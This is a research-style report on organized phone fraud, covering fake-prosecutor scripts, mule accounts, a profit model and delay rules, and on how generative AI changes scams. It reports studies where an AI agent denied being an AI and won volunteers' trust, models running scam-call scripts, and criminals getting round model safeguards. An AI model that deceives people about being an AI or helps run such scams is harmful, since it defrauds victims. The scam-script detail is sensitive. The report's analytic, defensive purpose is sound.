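# Lessons from National Crackdowns on Organized Phone Fraud for AI-Enabled Scams

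## How organized phone fraud works and how it makes money

In organized phone fraud, a gang telephones large numbers of people, poses as someone they trust or fear, and talks a few of them into handing over their savings. In South Korea this is usually called voice phishing. The caller may pose as a police officer or prosecutor, a bank employee offering a cheaper loan, or a relative in trouble. Japanese police call it special fraud. Miyazaki Prefecture's *特殊詐欺、ＳＮＳ型投資・ロマンス詐欺事件 認知状況* (2026), a sheet of crime figures from southern Japan, defines this as winning a person's trust by telephone or social media, without meeting them, and then cheating them out of money. The gang may take the money by bank transfer, as cash handed to a courier, through a bank card, or as electronic money or cryptocurrency. Since April 2026 the Japanese police have counted fake-police fraud separately from the older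 fraud in which the caller pretends to be the victim's son. Fake-police fraud also catches younger people, whereas the victims of the older fraud were almost all elderly.

Phone fraud gangs follow a similar sequence, which Choi, Lee and Chun (2017) reconstructed in *Voice phishing fraud and its modus operandi* from 182 South Korean case files and interviews with 20 detectives. The gang recruits callers and writes scripts, phones people in bulk, then withdraws the money victims send and wires it to the organisers. Other kinds of online fraud share this outline. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet* (2023), an Australian review, lists communication with the victim, the recruitment of helpers and the use of money mules as the elements common to all of them.

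### A fake-prosecutor call from start to finish

One gang that went through every stage operated from the Chinese cities of Qingdao and Dalian between July 2017 and July 2019. Its main character was a fake prosecutor called Han Gang-sik, a name taken from the film *The King*. The gang took about 2.9 billion won from 58 people, according to *"Han Gang-sik Prosecutor" Voice Phishing Gang That Extorted 2.9 Billion Won Caught*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Asia Economy. The average loss was about 50 million won, or some $33,000 at 2026 exchange rates.

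*When Voice Phishing met Malicious Android App*, a security conference paper by Jang, Kwak and colleagues, maps how phone fraud gangs are organised and puts a database of personal information at the start of their supply chain. A list of leaked names and numbers is more useful than the random dialling described in older case files, because the caller can begin by asking for the person by name.

The Qingdao gang got its victims to call first. Its call-centre manager sent text messages confirming a payment at an online shop. When people who had bought nothing called, a gang member posing as a shop employee told them a thief must be using their identity and offered to report it to the police. Another member then played an officer of the police cyber unit and pretended to connect the victim to the prosecutor in charge.

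Much of the deception depends on caller ID spoofing, which makes a call show a number that is not the caller's own. *Scams in modern societies* (2020) describes the Chinese version of the fraud, in which the victim hears the caller ring the police, then hears a recorded police-station greeting while the phone displays that station's number. The Qingdao gang went further and got its victims to install a malicious app, after which any victim who rang the real investigators to check reached the gang instead.

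In *HearMeOut*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) analyzed 1,017 Android apps of this kind and found that 978 rerouted outgoing calls. Each app held an average of 791 phone numbers to intercept, mostly those of banks, lenders and government offices. About half played a recorded greeting to make victims think they had reached the right switchboard. In a test with volunteers, 87 percent of those without a warning tool did not notice that someone else had answered. The standard advice to hang up and call the official number therefore fails on a phone that reroutes calls.

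The callers follow a script. South Korean police released records of fake-prosecutor calls from 2015 to 2019, and *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 571 of them, with two professional crime profilers labelling the purpose of each thing the caller said. The caller confirms the person's name, gives a name and an office, and asks whether the person knows a certain man, in one example a 47-year-old former civil servant. The person does not, because the man is invented. The caller says the man led a fraud ring and that investigators found bank books in the person's name when they arrested him. According to the caller, either the person sold those accounts, which is a crime, or somebody stole their identity. The caller claims to lean toward identity theft but says a victim has to prove it.

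The proof is a recorded interview. The caller warns that a court will reject a recording with another person's voice on it, asks whether the victim is at home or at work, and forbids them to mention the case to anyone until the investigation has cleared them. These rules sound like legal procedure, but they also keep the victim away from a colleague or relative who would tell them to hang up. The caller then asks for the information the gang wants, which is where the victim banks, how many accounts they have, and how much is in them that day. The caller warns that a figure off by more than 1 million won could lead to a frozen account and an arrest warrant.

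Callers rarely depart from this order. Kim and colleagues counted how often each kind of statement followed another and found 251 pairings that occurred much more often than chance would predict. In 291 instances, for example, the caller went straight from the purpose of the call to the question about the fictional suspect. The order also seems to help persuade the listener. Thirty volunteers heard an acted version without any warnings and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they suspected the speaker of being a scammer. Their average suspicion fell from 5.07 at the introduction to 4.13 at the recorded interview, and rose again to 5.23 only when the speaker asked about money. The volunteers knew beforehand that the call might be a fraud, so the ratings are probably too high, but the dip in the middle is more informative.

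Newer gangs stretch the isolation from an hour to several days. South Korean police described the method to Financial News in *'Impersonating Institutions Voice Phishing' Half of the Victims are in Their 20s* (2025). A fake website shows an arrest warrant in the victim's name. The gang then insists that the victim use a second phone or an encrypted messenger such as Signal or Telegram, and tells them to check into a motel as "temporary probation", which the police call self-confinement. In one case, from Asia Economy's *"Self-Confinement" at Motel with 50 Million Won... Woman in Her 20s Tricked*, the victim spent four days alone in a motel and took out a loan to make up 50 million won in cash. Police traced the malicious app on her phone and reached her just before she handed over the money.

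When the victim is frightened enough, the fake prosecutor offers a way out. The Qingdao gang told victims that criminals were using their accounts and that, until the investigation closed, their money would be safe in a "national safety account", which did not exist. An elderly couple in Goyang, near Seoul, got as far as gathering 1.5 billion won of savings into one account, ready to transfer, Asia Economy reported in *Their Life Savings of 1.5 Billion Won Nearly Lost in an Instant*. The husband had searched for his name on a fake Supreme Prosecutors' Office website and found it listed with a case number. When real police officers came to the door, the couple at first distrusted them.

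The safe account is actually a mule account. Mule accounts are bank, payment or crypto accounts, often rented or bought, that receive stolen money and pass it on. Gangs use many of them. Asia Economy reported on one prosecution in which a broker and the account holders supplied 18 accounts, which the gang used to take about 400 million won from eight victims. Each transfer goes from the victim's bank (the sending bank) to the bank that holds the mule account (the receiving bank). Either bank can stop the money while it is still in the banking system.

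The last stage is the cash-out, in which the gang quickly turns the money into cash, crypto or goods that banks can no longer freeze. Asia Economy's *Participation in Crimes Lured by 'Kkul Alba Job Recruitment'* describes one cash-out network in which Seoul police arrested 65 people. Police found that one layer collected from victims, a second collected from the first, and a third sent the proceeds abroad. Some of the value was carried as gift certificates in a paper bag. Crypto can make those layers unnecessary. In June 2026, a young man who believed the customs service was investigating him bought 50 million won of virtual assets and sent them to a wallet the callers had named. He went to the police immediately afterwards, but the money was already gone, according to Kim Do-yoon's *Police launch intensive probe into voice phishing scam linked to mother-son deaths* (2026). The Financial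 Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reports in *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026) that a growing number of schemes arrange their laundering before the first victim pays.

### Who does what in a gang

The people who talk to victims are only one part of the business. Asia Economy's *"Who Still Falls for It?" They Mocked* lists a boss who runs the operation, a manager who trains the staff, the call centre, and cash collectors who withdraw the money or pick it up from the victim in person. The chart by Jang and colleagues adds a manager of bank accounts inside the gang, a dealer who sources the accounts, and the holders who sell them. Gangs that use malicious apps also have a developer, people to run the servers, and an agent who talks victims through the installation. In a Busan case reported in Kim Yong-woo's *Called 112, but a voice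 phishing gang member answered*, police detained a man whose job was to manage relay devices, which give calls from abroad a domestic number.

Pay and risk are very uneven across these jobs. A cash collector may be a student who answered an advertisement. Asia Economy's *Hired through Gyocharo and Albamon... Even 2030s Involved in Voice Phishing* describes one who expected 100,000 to 200,000 won per delivery. The student collected 47.8 million won from four victims in about a month and went to prison for ten months. If there was one delivery per victim, the student could expect at most 800,000 won, under 2 percent of the money. Callers are harder to replace because they must speak the victims' language and pass for officials. Choi, Lee and Button's *Korean-targeted human trafficking for cyber scam operations* describes networks in Cambodia that recruit Koreans and coerce them into defrauding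 other Koreans. Many such callers work in scam compounds, which are guarded sites now mostly in Southeast Asia.

This arrangement protects the people at the top. When investigators first caught members of the Qingdao gang in 2019, those members denied everything. The investigators could not identify most of the others and suspended the case. A joint government team reopened it years later and booked 27 people, but the mastermind was still abroad.

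### Payments the victim makes and payments a thief makes

In the fake-prosecutor call, the victim makes the transfer, so the bank sees its own customer using the right password, often on their usual phone. This is an authorised payment scam, known in the United Kingdom as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. In an unauthorised payment, a thief uses a stolen card or password, and the customer finds out afterwards.

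Whether the customer or the fraudster made the transfer matters most for who bears the loss. In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation E limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days, even if the customer was careless. The rule does not limit the loss when customers made the transfer themselves. South Korea's *Special Act on the Prevention of Telecommunications-based Financial Fraud* (2011), by contrast, uses one term for both inducing a person to send money and using details extracted from the person to send it. It also covers cash that the victim hands over or withdraws, and it includes fake loans but not fake sales of goods. The two kinds of transfer can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a gang with remote control of a victim's phone can open the banking app itself.

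Mules are necessary in both cases. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) explains why, using unauthorised payments. A transfer out of a victim's account is traceable, and the bank can reverse it. The mule receives this reversible payment and sends on an irreversible one, such as a wire abroad. Suppose the thief moves $100 and the mule keeps 10 percent. The victim is down $100, the mule is up $10 and the thief is up $90. When the victim complains, the bank restores the $100 and takes it back from the mule, who ends up losing the $90 that the thief gained. If the victim authorised the payment, the bank may owe no refund, and the victim bears the loss if the money moves on before anyone reverses the transfer.

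### The arithmetic of a call

Most people a gang contacts never pay anything. What it can expect to earn from each of them is

expected profit per person contacted = a × b × s × m × L − c

The first four terms are pass rates, the share of attempts that get through each stage. L is the amount taken, and c is the contact cost, the average amount the gang spends on each person it tries to defraud. The values below are invented to make the multiplication easy and are not estimates for any real gang.

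| Term | Meaning | Invented value | Measures that act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | chance that the person answers | 0.3 | call blocking |
| b | chance that a person who answers agrees to pay | 0.005 | warnings |
| s | chance that nobody stops the payment | 0.7 | delays and detection |
| m | chance that the money gets out before a bank freezes it | 0.8 | account freezes |
| L | sum taken | $10,000 | caps on transfers |
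| c | contact cost | $2 | raids on call centres |

With these figures, of the 10,000 people the gang contacts, 3,000 answer and 15 agree to pay. Between ten and eleven payments go through, and the gang collects about eight of them. It takes in $8.40 per person contacted, which leaves a profit of $6.40 after the $2 contact cost.

If banks delay more transfers and freeze accounts faster, so that s and m both halve, to 0.35 and 0.4, income falls to a quarter, $2.10, and profit to $0.10. Neither control is especially good, since 35 percent of the payments still go through and the gang still gets 40 percent of that money out. But because the terms multiply, two such controls at different stages cut income as much as one that stops three in four of the payments that would otherwise go through. The formula also leaves out the mule's commission. At 10 percent, income drops to $1.89 and the gang loses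 11 cents on every person it contacts.

The gang can respond by raising L, the amount it takes from each paying victim. It breaks even at about $2,400 with the original pass rates and at about $9,500 after the two controls. If it doubles L to $20,000 by persuading victims to borrow, profit rises back to $2.20 per person contacted. The days that callers spend on a victim in a motel add little to the cost because so few people get that far. An extra $200 of work on each of the 15 who agree comes to 30 cents per person contacted. However, larger sums may attract more attention from the bank, which would lower s. The gang can also move to another payment method, channel, victim group or country, which is known as displacement.

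Few researchers have been able to measure how often contact produces a victim in a real fraud. *Give and Take* (Liu, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) did so for cryptocurrency giveaway scams, which promise to multiply whatever the victim sends. About one scam tweet in 1,000 produced a victim, as did about four in every 100,000 views of a scam livestream. These rates are per tweet and per view, and phone gangs' rates may be higher or lower, but they show how a fraud can make money when very few contacts produce a victim, if each contact costs almost nothing.

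Two of the measures in the table, delay rules and fraud detection systems, are meant to lower s. A delay rule holds a transfer or withdrawal for a set time so that someone can cancel or check it. A fraud detection system is bank software that scores transactions as they happen. The British reimbursement requirement, in force since October 2024, makes banks refund most victims of authorised payment scams. It doesn't change any term directly, but it gives banks a reason to reduce s and m. Raids raise c because a gang that has to move and train new callers spends more on each contact, while generative AI lowers c.

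Anything that wastes a caller's time also raises c. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) simulates scammers who pay for every turn of a conversation and sometimes reach decoys that will never send money. The scammers lost money on average once somewhat more than 55 percent of their contacts were decoys.

Raids also reduce the number of people a gang can contact, which profit per contact doesn't measure. Total profit depends on how many callers the gang has and how many mule accounts it can fill. Florêncio and Herley argue that there are too few mules to empty all the accounts whose passwords are stolen, which would explain why criminals sold bank credentials for around 5 percent of their face value. If the same holds for phone fraud, a gang that doubles its calls without finding more mule accounts earns little extra, and closing mule accounts reduces total profit even if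 each successful call brings in as much as before.

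## What generative AI has changed in scams so far

Much of the work in a phone fraud gang is talking, which generative AI can automate. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can respond to whatever a victim says, and speech software can read the response aloud in a stock voice or a copy of a specific person's voice. In the profit formula, these tools could raise b, the chance that a person who answers agrees to pay, and should lower c, the contact cost. They have little effect on m, because a chatbot cannot collect cash or open a bank account in its own name. Laboratory experiments since 2025 suggest that a model can carry the conversation without a human caller, but studies of working criminals have found slower and narrower change.

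### A week of messages from a machine

The fullest evidence concerns romance baiting, in which a scammer befriends a stranger online for weeks and then steers them to a fake investment site. The scam is carried out by text message and takes far longer than a fake-prosecutor call, but the division of labour is similar. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews conducted between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders. Of these, 115 had done the low-level work, mostly as trafficking victims, and 30 had held higher posts such as team leader, compound manager or money launderer.

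The insiders described three stages. Workers message large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or suspicious. They build trust with the rest over weeks, following a playbook. Then they hand the victim to a senior colleague, who gets the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the first two stages, spending their days on scripted chat. This head count covers a single division and doesn't measure whether a model could do those jobs as well, but the paper's abstract presents it as the share of scam labour that consists of systematized conversation and would be easy to automate.

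All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT every day. They pasted in a rough draft or the victim's latest messages and got back a polished reply, often in a language they did not speak. Brief video calls with a swapped face were also routine. Fewer than 35 percent described attempts at automation, such as letting a model write the opening messages or having one worker answer several victims at once. None reported a model that built a victim's trust by itself. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

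Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could do the trust-building alone. They recruited 36 volunteers through one university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22. Each volunteer expected to chat on WhatsApp with two people for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person from the university with six hours of training in scam tactics. The other was an agent, a program that runs a language model repeatedly with a memory and a plan. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries. The agent paused before answering, made small typing mistakes and denied being an AI.

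The volunteers trusted the agent more, and the difference in overall trust scores was statistically significant (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and weaker for perceived reliability (p = 0.076). Volunteers sent the agent between 70 and 80 percent of all their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive". A few wondered during the week whether they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided that they were not. One asked outright and believed the agent's reply that it was typing between work projects. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which.

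On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. Of the 22 volunteers, 46 percent (about ten people) installed the productivity app that the agent recommended, while 18 percent (about four) installed the puzzle app that the human partner recommended.

The 46 percent cannot stand in for b, which the profit example set at half a percent of those who answer. Installing a free app at a friend's suggestion is a much smaller step than handing over savings, and the volunteers could delete the app a minute later. They had also agreed to keep chatting for a week, so the trial skipped the early stage at which most real targets stop replying. The comparison with human partners is limited too. Those partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, and the two sides were promoting different apps. The margin of ten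 against four is also small. If the requests had gone to two separate groups of 22, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide roughly one time in ten. The better-supported finding is that a model from early 2025 could keep up a friendship for a week with educated adults who did not realise it was an AI.

The last part of the study tested content filters, the software that AI companies offer developers for spotting harmful text. Sending real victims' conversations to outside companies would have been unethical, so Gressel and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0 percent of the dialogues, OpenAI's Moderation tool 18.8 percent and Google's Perspective 1.6 percent. Every flag was a mistake, such as a friendly joke marked as harassment, so the paper reports a detection rate of 0.0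 percent.

The romance dialogues stopped before any request for money, so they were almost entirely friendly chat, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag many conversations between real friends. Llama Guard did much better on openly threatening or deceptive material. It flagged 97.6 percent of dialogues in which the caller posed as a tax official and 75.6 percent of those about a supposed overpayment in an online sale. The other two filters, which mainly detect abusive language, flagged none of these dialogues. A fake-prosecutor call, with its arrest warrants and questions about bank balances, resembles the tax scam much more than the romance scam, so the 0.0 percent detection rate for romance dialogues probably does not apply to such calls.

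### Simulated scam calls

In *ScamAgents*, an experiment closer to phone fraud, Badhe (2025) built an agent that plans a scam call step by step and produces the caller's side of it. The five scenarios were a health insurance check, a lottery prize, a job application, a government benefit and a demand from the police or tax office. Five people rated 50 of the agent's transcripts, mixed with 50 from real scam calls, on a scale from 1 to 5. The real calls scored slightly higher for plausibility (3.6 against 3.4) and for how likely they were to convince an ordinary person (3.9 against 3.6). There were only five raters, and they read the calls, whereas a victim would hear them.

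Badhe also ran the agent 300 times against a simple program that played a compliant, sceptical or cautious victim. A run was a full success if the agent completed four steps, including gaining trust and drawing out sensitive information, without a refusal or a breakdown. Averaged over the five scenarios, Meta's Llama 3 70B succeeded fully in 69 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4 in 60 percent and Claude 3.7 in 49 percent. All three did worst when they posed as the police or the tax office.

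These percentages need some caution because the paper lists values such as 59 and 71, although 20 runs for each model in each scenario should produce only multiples of 5 percent. A bigger weakness is that the victim was a program following fixed rules, with no money at stake and no relative nearby to consult. The whole test took place in text, although the agent could also produce speech. Badhe therefore showed that three models could keep a scam script coherent against mild resistance, but did not measure how many people would pay at the end of such a call.

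### Cloned voices

Cloning software can now copy a person's voice from a short recording, which helps scammers who pose as a relative in trouble and need to sound like that relative. Scammers who pose as prosecutors have less need for it, because almost any voice can sound official.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) is the largest experiment on whether people accept such copies. In it, 1,290 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures, though in most trials the listener did not recognise the speaker. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), 304 listeners answered the same question about 220 ordinary speakers, whose voices were cloned with a different company's software. The table shows how often listeners answered that the two voices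 were the same person. The 2026 column is an average over all answers, and the 2025 column is the figure for the median listener.

| Pair of recordings | 2026 experiment, 1,290 listeners | 2025 experiment, 304 listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 69% | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 59% | 83% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 26% | 11% |

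In the newer experiment, a clone's pass rate was only ten points below that of a genuine recording. The clone passed more than twice as often as the real voice of another person of the same sex, age group and accent, which is roughly what a gang gets by using a human actor. Pass rates for both clones and genuine recordings were higher in the older experiment, probably because its speakers all recorded themselves answering the same kind of prompts. Tang and Groh took their recordings from separate interviews and podcasts, where one person's voice varies more.

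Listeners are also poor at telling whether a voice is artificial. Barrington and colleagues asked a second group of 300 to label single clips as real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4 percent of the real voices and 60.8 percent of the clones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, repeated the exercise with the opening lines of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams. Their 22 listeners got only 37.5 percent right, worse than guessing. The clips used just two artificial voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than people's ability in general. The listeners judged by pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice.

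These experiments leave out the listener who matters most in a relative-in-trouble call, a parent or grandparent who has known the voice for decades. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, another listening study, acknowledges this limitation in its own results. People have a detailed and robust memory of a partner's or friend's voice, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool someone who knows the speaker. None of the experiments included a bad phone line, crying or panic, all of which would help the gang.

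### What criminals and victims report

Two groups of researchers have tracked the spread of AI among criminals through their discussions of tools on open forums. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched more than 100 million posts and found 97,895 threads related to AI between November 2022 and December 2025. They sorted these by computer and read about 3,200 closely, then took a further sample up to July 2026.

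Cybercriminals showed plenty of interest in generative AI but used it unevenly. It had spread furthest in schemes that already depended on volume, such as websites built to collect advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. Beginners got little out of it because they could not tell when the model's code was wrong. Several sellers advertised chatbots made for crime, but the apparent makers of one admitted that it was only ChatGPT without restrictions. By late 2024, users were complaining that ways around mainstream models' safeguards stopped working after a week or a few days.

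Hughes and colleagues found no real discussion of successful voice or video fraud against companies. One forum user who sold sexual content using an invented face described answering customers with voice messages in a cloned voice, which made the customers more trusting. After January 2026 many more forum users adopted Claude for programming, much as the legitimate software industry did. Those who mentioned AI agents mostly used them for dull administrative work.

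In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, an English-language dark web forum, through January 2026. They ordered the communities by stage of a fraud, from hacking tools and stolen card data to attacks on banks and money laundering, and searched for 32 AI-related expressions.

Only 0.30 percent of the content in these communities mentioned AI. Mentions rose from 1.4 a month before the release of ChatGPT to 29.1 a month afterwards, but 62 percent of them were in the hacking community. The communities for attacking banks and for money laundering had eight mentions in total. The bank community first mentioned AI in May 2024 and the laundering community in February 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT.

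A keyword count misses anyone who uses a tool without naming it, and both studies cover only forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues note that they could not observe invitation-only groups or larger gangs, which helps explain the contrast with the scam compounds, where every recent interviewee used ChatGPT. The findings also differ because the compound interviews describe AI helping human workers write, while the forum researchers were looking for signs that it had changed the business.

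Some gangs have used AI to great effect in single cases. In January 2024 a finance employee in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with what appeared to be several familiar colleagues, including the chief financial officer, and authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (some $25.6 million). *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) reconstructs the sequence as an email, the video meeting and then instructions by message. The colleagues were deepfakes (artificial video and audio of real people) that the gang had recorded beforehand. The gang didn't need a model that could hold a conversation, because the employee saw colleagues who seemed to agree with one another and would have found it awkward to interrupt and check.

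The Hong Kong gang spent its effort on one employee who could move millions. In the invented profit example, about 8.4 payments of $10,000 get through for every 10,000 people contacted, so an ordinary call centre would have to contact about three million people to take in the same sum. The case shows how much AI can add to L when the target has access to that much money, but it is little evidence on whether AI makes mass calling cheaper.

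In April 2026, the FBI published its first separate count of complaints involving AI. Sundriyal and colleagues report that it recorded more than 22,000 for 2025, with losses of over $893 million. That is about $40,000 per complaint. Ashraf gives the FBI's totals for 2024 as 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses. The 2025 AI figures equal roughly 2.6 percent of those complaints and 5.4 percent of those losses.

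The count depends on victims noticing that AI was used, and the voice experiments suggest that many would not. It is probably too low for AI in general, because victims cannot tell whether a scammer used ChatGPT to translate messages. It may be too high for cloned voices, because a victim who paid a stranger posing as their son may find it easier to believe afterwards that the voice was a perfect copy.

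### Why the laboratory runs ahead of the field

The experiments and the field studies measure different things. An experiment measures what an agent can do once a researcher has built it and someone has agreed to talk to it. A gang has to find the person, keep the software running, collect the money and make more profit than it does with its existing methods. Hughes and colleagues argue that laboratory demonstrations are therefore a poor guide to what criminals will adopt. Existing methods such as premade scripts, copied websites and stolen photographs are old, cheap and reliable.

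Cheap human labour also slows the adoption of AI. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed still found trafficked workers cheaper than a model, and they did not want to risk weeks of work by letting a machine handle the final conversation about money. Safeguards slow adoption too, although a determined user can get past them. Hughes and colleagues found that having to do so again every few days kept small operators from building anything large on a mainstream model.

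The conversation experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were released between 2023 and early 2025 and have since been replaced several times. The strongest public models in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A model that can follow a plan for that long should handle an hour-long phone call better than earlier models did, so the laboratory figures probably understate what an agent could do now if the company running the model allowed it.

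The field evidence is also dated. The compound interviews ended in 2025, the Dread data in January 2026 and the other forum data in July 2026, so none of them would include a gang that automated its calls in autumn 2026.

### The profit example with a cheaper caller

Suppose automation works and lowers the contact cost in the earlier profit example from $2 to $0.10, with everything else unchanged. The $0.10 is invented, like the other values. The real cost depends on what model and telephone companies charge and on whether a hosted model will run the call at all.

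| | Human callers, c = $2 | Automated callers, c = $0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per person contacted, no controls | $6.40 | $8.30 |
| Profit after the two controls | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Profit after the two controls and a 10 percent mule commission | −$0.11 | $1.79 |
| Smallest sum per victim that breaks even after the controls | about $9,500 | about $480 |

With more transfers delayed and accounts frozen faster, each contact still brings in $2.10. The automated gang keeps $2.00 of that, so controls that ruined a human call centre still leave the automated gang with a profit.

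To ruin the automated gang, controls would have to remove almost 99 percent of its original income, compared with 76 percent before. If s and m fell by the same proportion, s would have to drop from 0.7 to about 0.08 and m from 0.8 to about 0.09. Banks would then have to stop more than nine in ten fraudulent payments and freeze more than nine in ten of those that got through.

The last row of the table suggests that capping transfers would do less to stop automated gangs than gangs with human callers. With both controls in place, a gang with human callers needs to take $9,500 from each victim, so a $5,000 cap would put it out of business. An automated gang would still make money under that cap, and could profitably target people with only a few hundred dollars in the bank.

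The automated gang also doesn't need to be very persuasive. After the controls, it breaks even if about one in 4,200 people who answer agrees to pay, compared with one in 200 in the example. An agent could therefore be about twenty times worse than a human caller at getting people to pay and still cover its costs. This weakens one of the objections to the laboratory studies, because whether a model talks as well as a trained scammer matters much less when a call costs ten cents than when it is expensive.

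### What still limits the number of victims

Even if each contact earned $2.00, an automated gang could not keep dialling without limit, because it would run out of things that a language model does not supply.

One of them is phone numbers. Suppose a working number costs the gang $20 and the phone company blocks it after 500 calls. That adds four cents to each contact, which an automated gang would hardly notice. If the company blocks the number after ten calls, it adds $2, which raises the cost per contact to $2.10 and reduces the profit after the two controls to zero. Strict enough limits on numbers could therefore restore the cost that automation removed.

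Scammers who make contact online have a similar expense. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the identity documents behind a social media or dating profile often cost between $70 and $100. A $100 profile that reaches 1,000 people before the platform closes it costs ten cents a contact, as much as the whole automated conversation in the example. Hughes and colleagues have also seen a marked rise since January 2026 in forum talk of phone farms, large sets of real handsets that users run to get around platforms' device checks. With conversation easy to automate, these users were putting their effort into looking like many separate people.

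The number of people who answer is also limited, and if one gang multiplies its calls, others can do the same to the same public. Forum users said that constant exposure to automated messages was making romance-scam targets more suspicious, and some complained that lonely people were now talking to legitimate chatbots. These changes lower a or b in the formula. An automated gang can keep operating for a long time as they fall, because after the controls it breaks even when only about 1.4 percent of people answer, whereas a human call centre in the same position would have closed long before.

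The supply of mule accounts sets a harder limit. After the two controls, about five in every 10,000 people contacted send a payment that reaches a mule account. Suppose the gang can find accounts for 100 such payments a month. It reaches that limit by contacting about 190,000 people, gets 40 of the payments out before the banks freeze the rest, and takes in $400,000. More calls that month would bring in no more money, because the gang has no accounts left to receive the payments.

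Automation still raises that gang's monthly profit from about $19,000 to about $381,000, because contacting 190,000 people costs about $381,000 with human callers and $19,000 with automated ones. But the gang can then earn more only by finding more accounts. If it contacted ten million people, it would need accounts for about 5,250 payments. In the South Korean prosecution described earlier, 18 accounts served eight victims. At that ratio the gang would need nearly 12,000 accounts, each with a holder whom it must recruit and the police can trace.

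The limit on mule accounts can rise, because a richer gang can pay more for them. In the example, room for one more payment is worth about $190 to a human call centre and $3,800 to an automated one. If automated gangs bid up the price of accounts, more people may sell theirs. Mules would still be the bottleneck in bank fraud, as Florêncio and Herley argue, but much of the money that gangs save on callers would go to the account holders and the brokers who find them. Each account that a bank closes also costs an automated gang about twenty times as much profit as it costs one with human callers.

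Getting the money out of the accounts remains specialised work. Sundriyal and colleagues counted 3,478 people who wrote in the laundering community on Dread, against more than 25,000 in the communities that share fraud techniques. Only 259 people were active in both the laundering and the bank communities, less than a third of the number expected by chance. Posts about laundering drew more replies than posts about any other stage, possibly because each case depends on the country, the kind of funds and how long the person can wait. AI may soon do this work, and Sundriyal and colleagues expect any serious operational use of AI to appear in laundering first. So far, Hughes and colleagues have found no market on the open forums for AI services that automate the cash-out.

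Crypto lets gangs get around both of these last limits. The young South Korean who bought 50 million won of virtual assets and sent them to the callers' wallet did the mule's work himself. A gang that can talk victims through such a purchase doesn't need bank accounts in other people's names, and an automated caller can patiently repeat the instructions to thousands of victims.

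## Delaying transfers and withdrawals

A gang that automates its callers still has to get the victim's money out of the banking system, and a delay rule gives the victim more time to stop the money leaving. ATM Marketplace's *S Korea makes a move to foil phishing scams* (2012) quotes an official of the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), South Korea's financial watchdog, as saying that most victims realised immediately after sending the money that they had been cheated, but that in about 75 percent of cases the gang had emptied the mule account within ten minutes.

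The wait can apply at either end of the payment. If the sending bank holds the transfer, the victim can cancel it before the gang receives anything. This lowers s in the profit formula, the chance that nobody stops the payment. If the receiving bank accepts the money but blocks withdrawals, the victim has to report the fraud and the bank has to freeze the account before the wait runs out. This lowers m, the chance that the money gets out before a freeze. Banks also use cooling-off periods, which stop customers from making large payments for some hours or days after they open an account or register a new device.

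Someone, usually the victim, has to notice that a payment is fraudulent, because a delay alone does not reveal this to either bank. A delay therefore saves only victims who realise they have been defrauded after the gang would otherwise have cashed out and before the hold ends. A victim who realises after two minutes may be in time without a delay, and a 24-hour hold does not help one who believes a fake prosecutor for four days.

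### China's 24-hour wait at cash machines

From 1 December 2016, Chinese banks held individuals' ATM transfers to other people for 24 hours, during which the sender could cancel them. Transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank still went through at once. China Daily's *China regulates banking cards to counter telecom fraud* reports that the same package of rules limited each person to one full-service account per bank, which should have made mule accounts scarcer.

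The central bank, the People's Bank of China (PBC), drafted the rule in response to one trick. At the time, callers were leading nearly half of all victims of phone and online fraud to ATMs. PBC officials explained in 2019 that most of those victims used the machines' English-language screens and did not know that they were transferring money. If victims can't read the screen, a caller can tell them which keys to press and lie about what the keys do.

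On the first morning of the full-day hold, a customer in Zhangjiajie, Hunan Province, sent 28,000 yuan (about $4,000 at the time) from an ATM after mistaking a caller for a friend. The customer soon became suspicious and ran into a branch of the state-owned bank ICBC at about 9:35, and a teller had revoked the transfer by 9:45. ICBC's *Telecom Fraud Intercepted on the First Day* (2016) presents this as the first such interception in China. A one-hour hold would probably have saved the same money.

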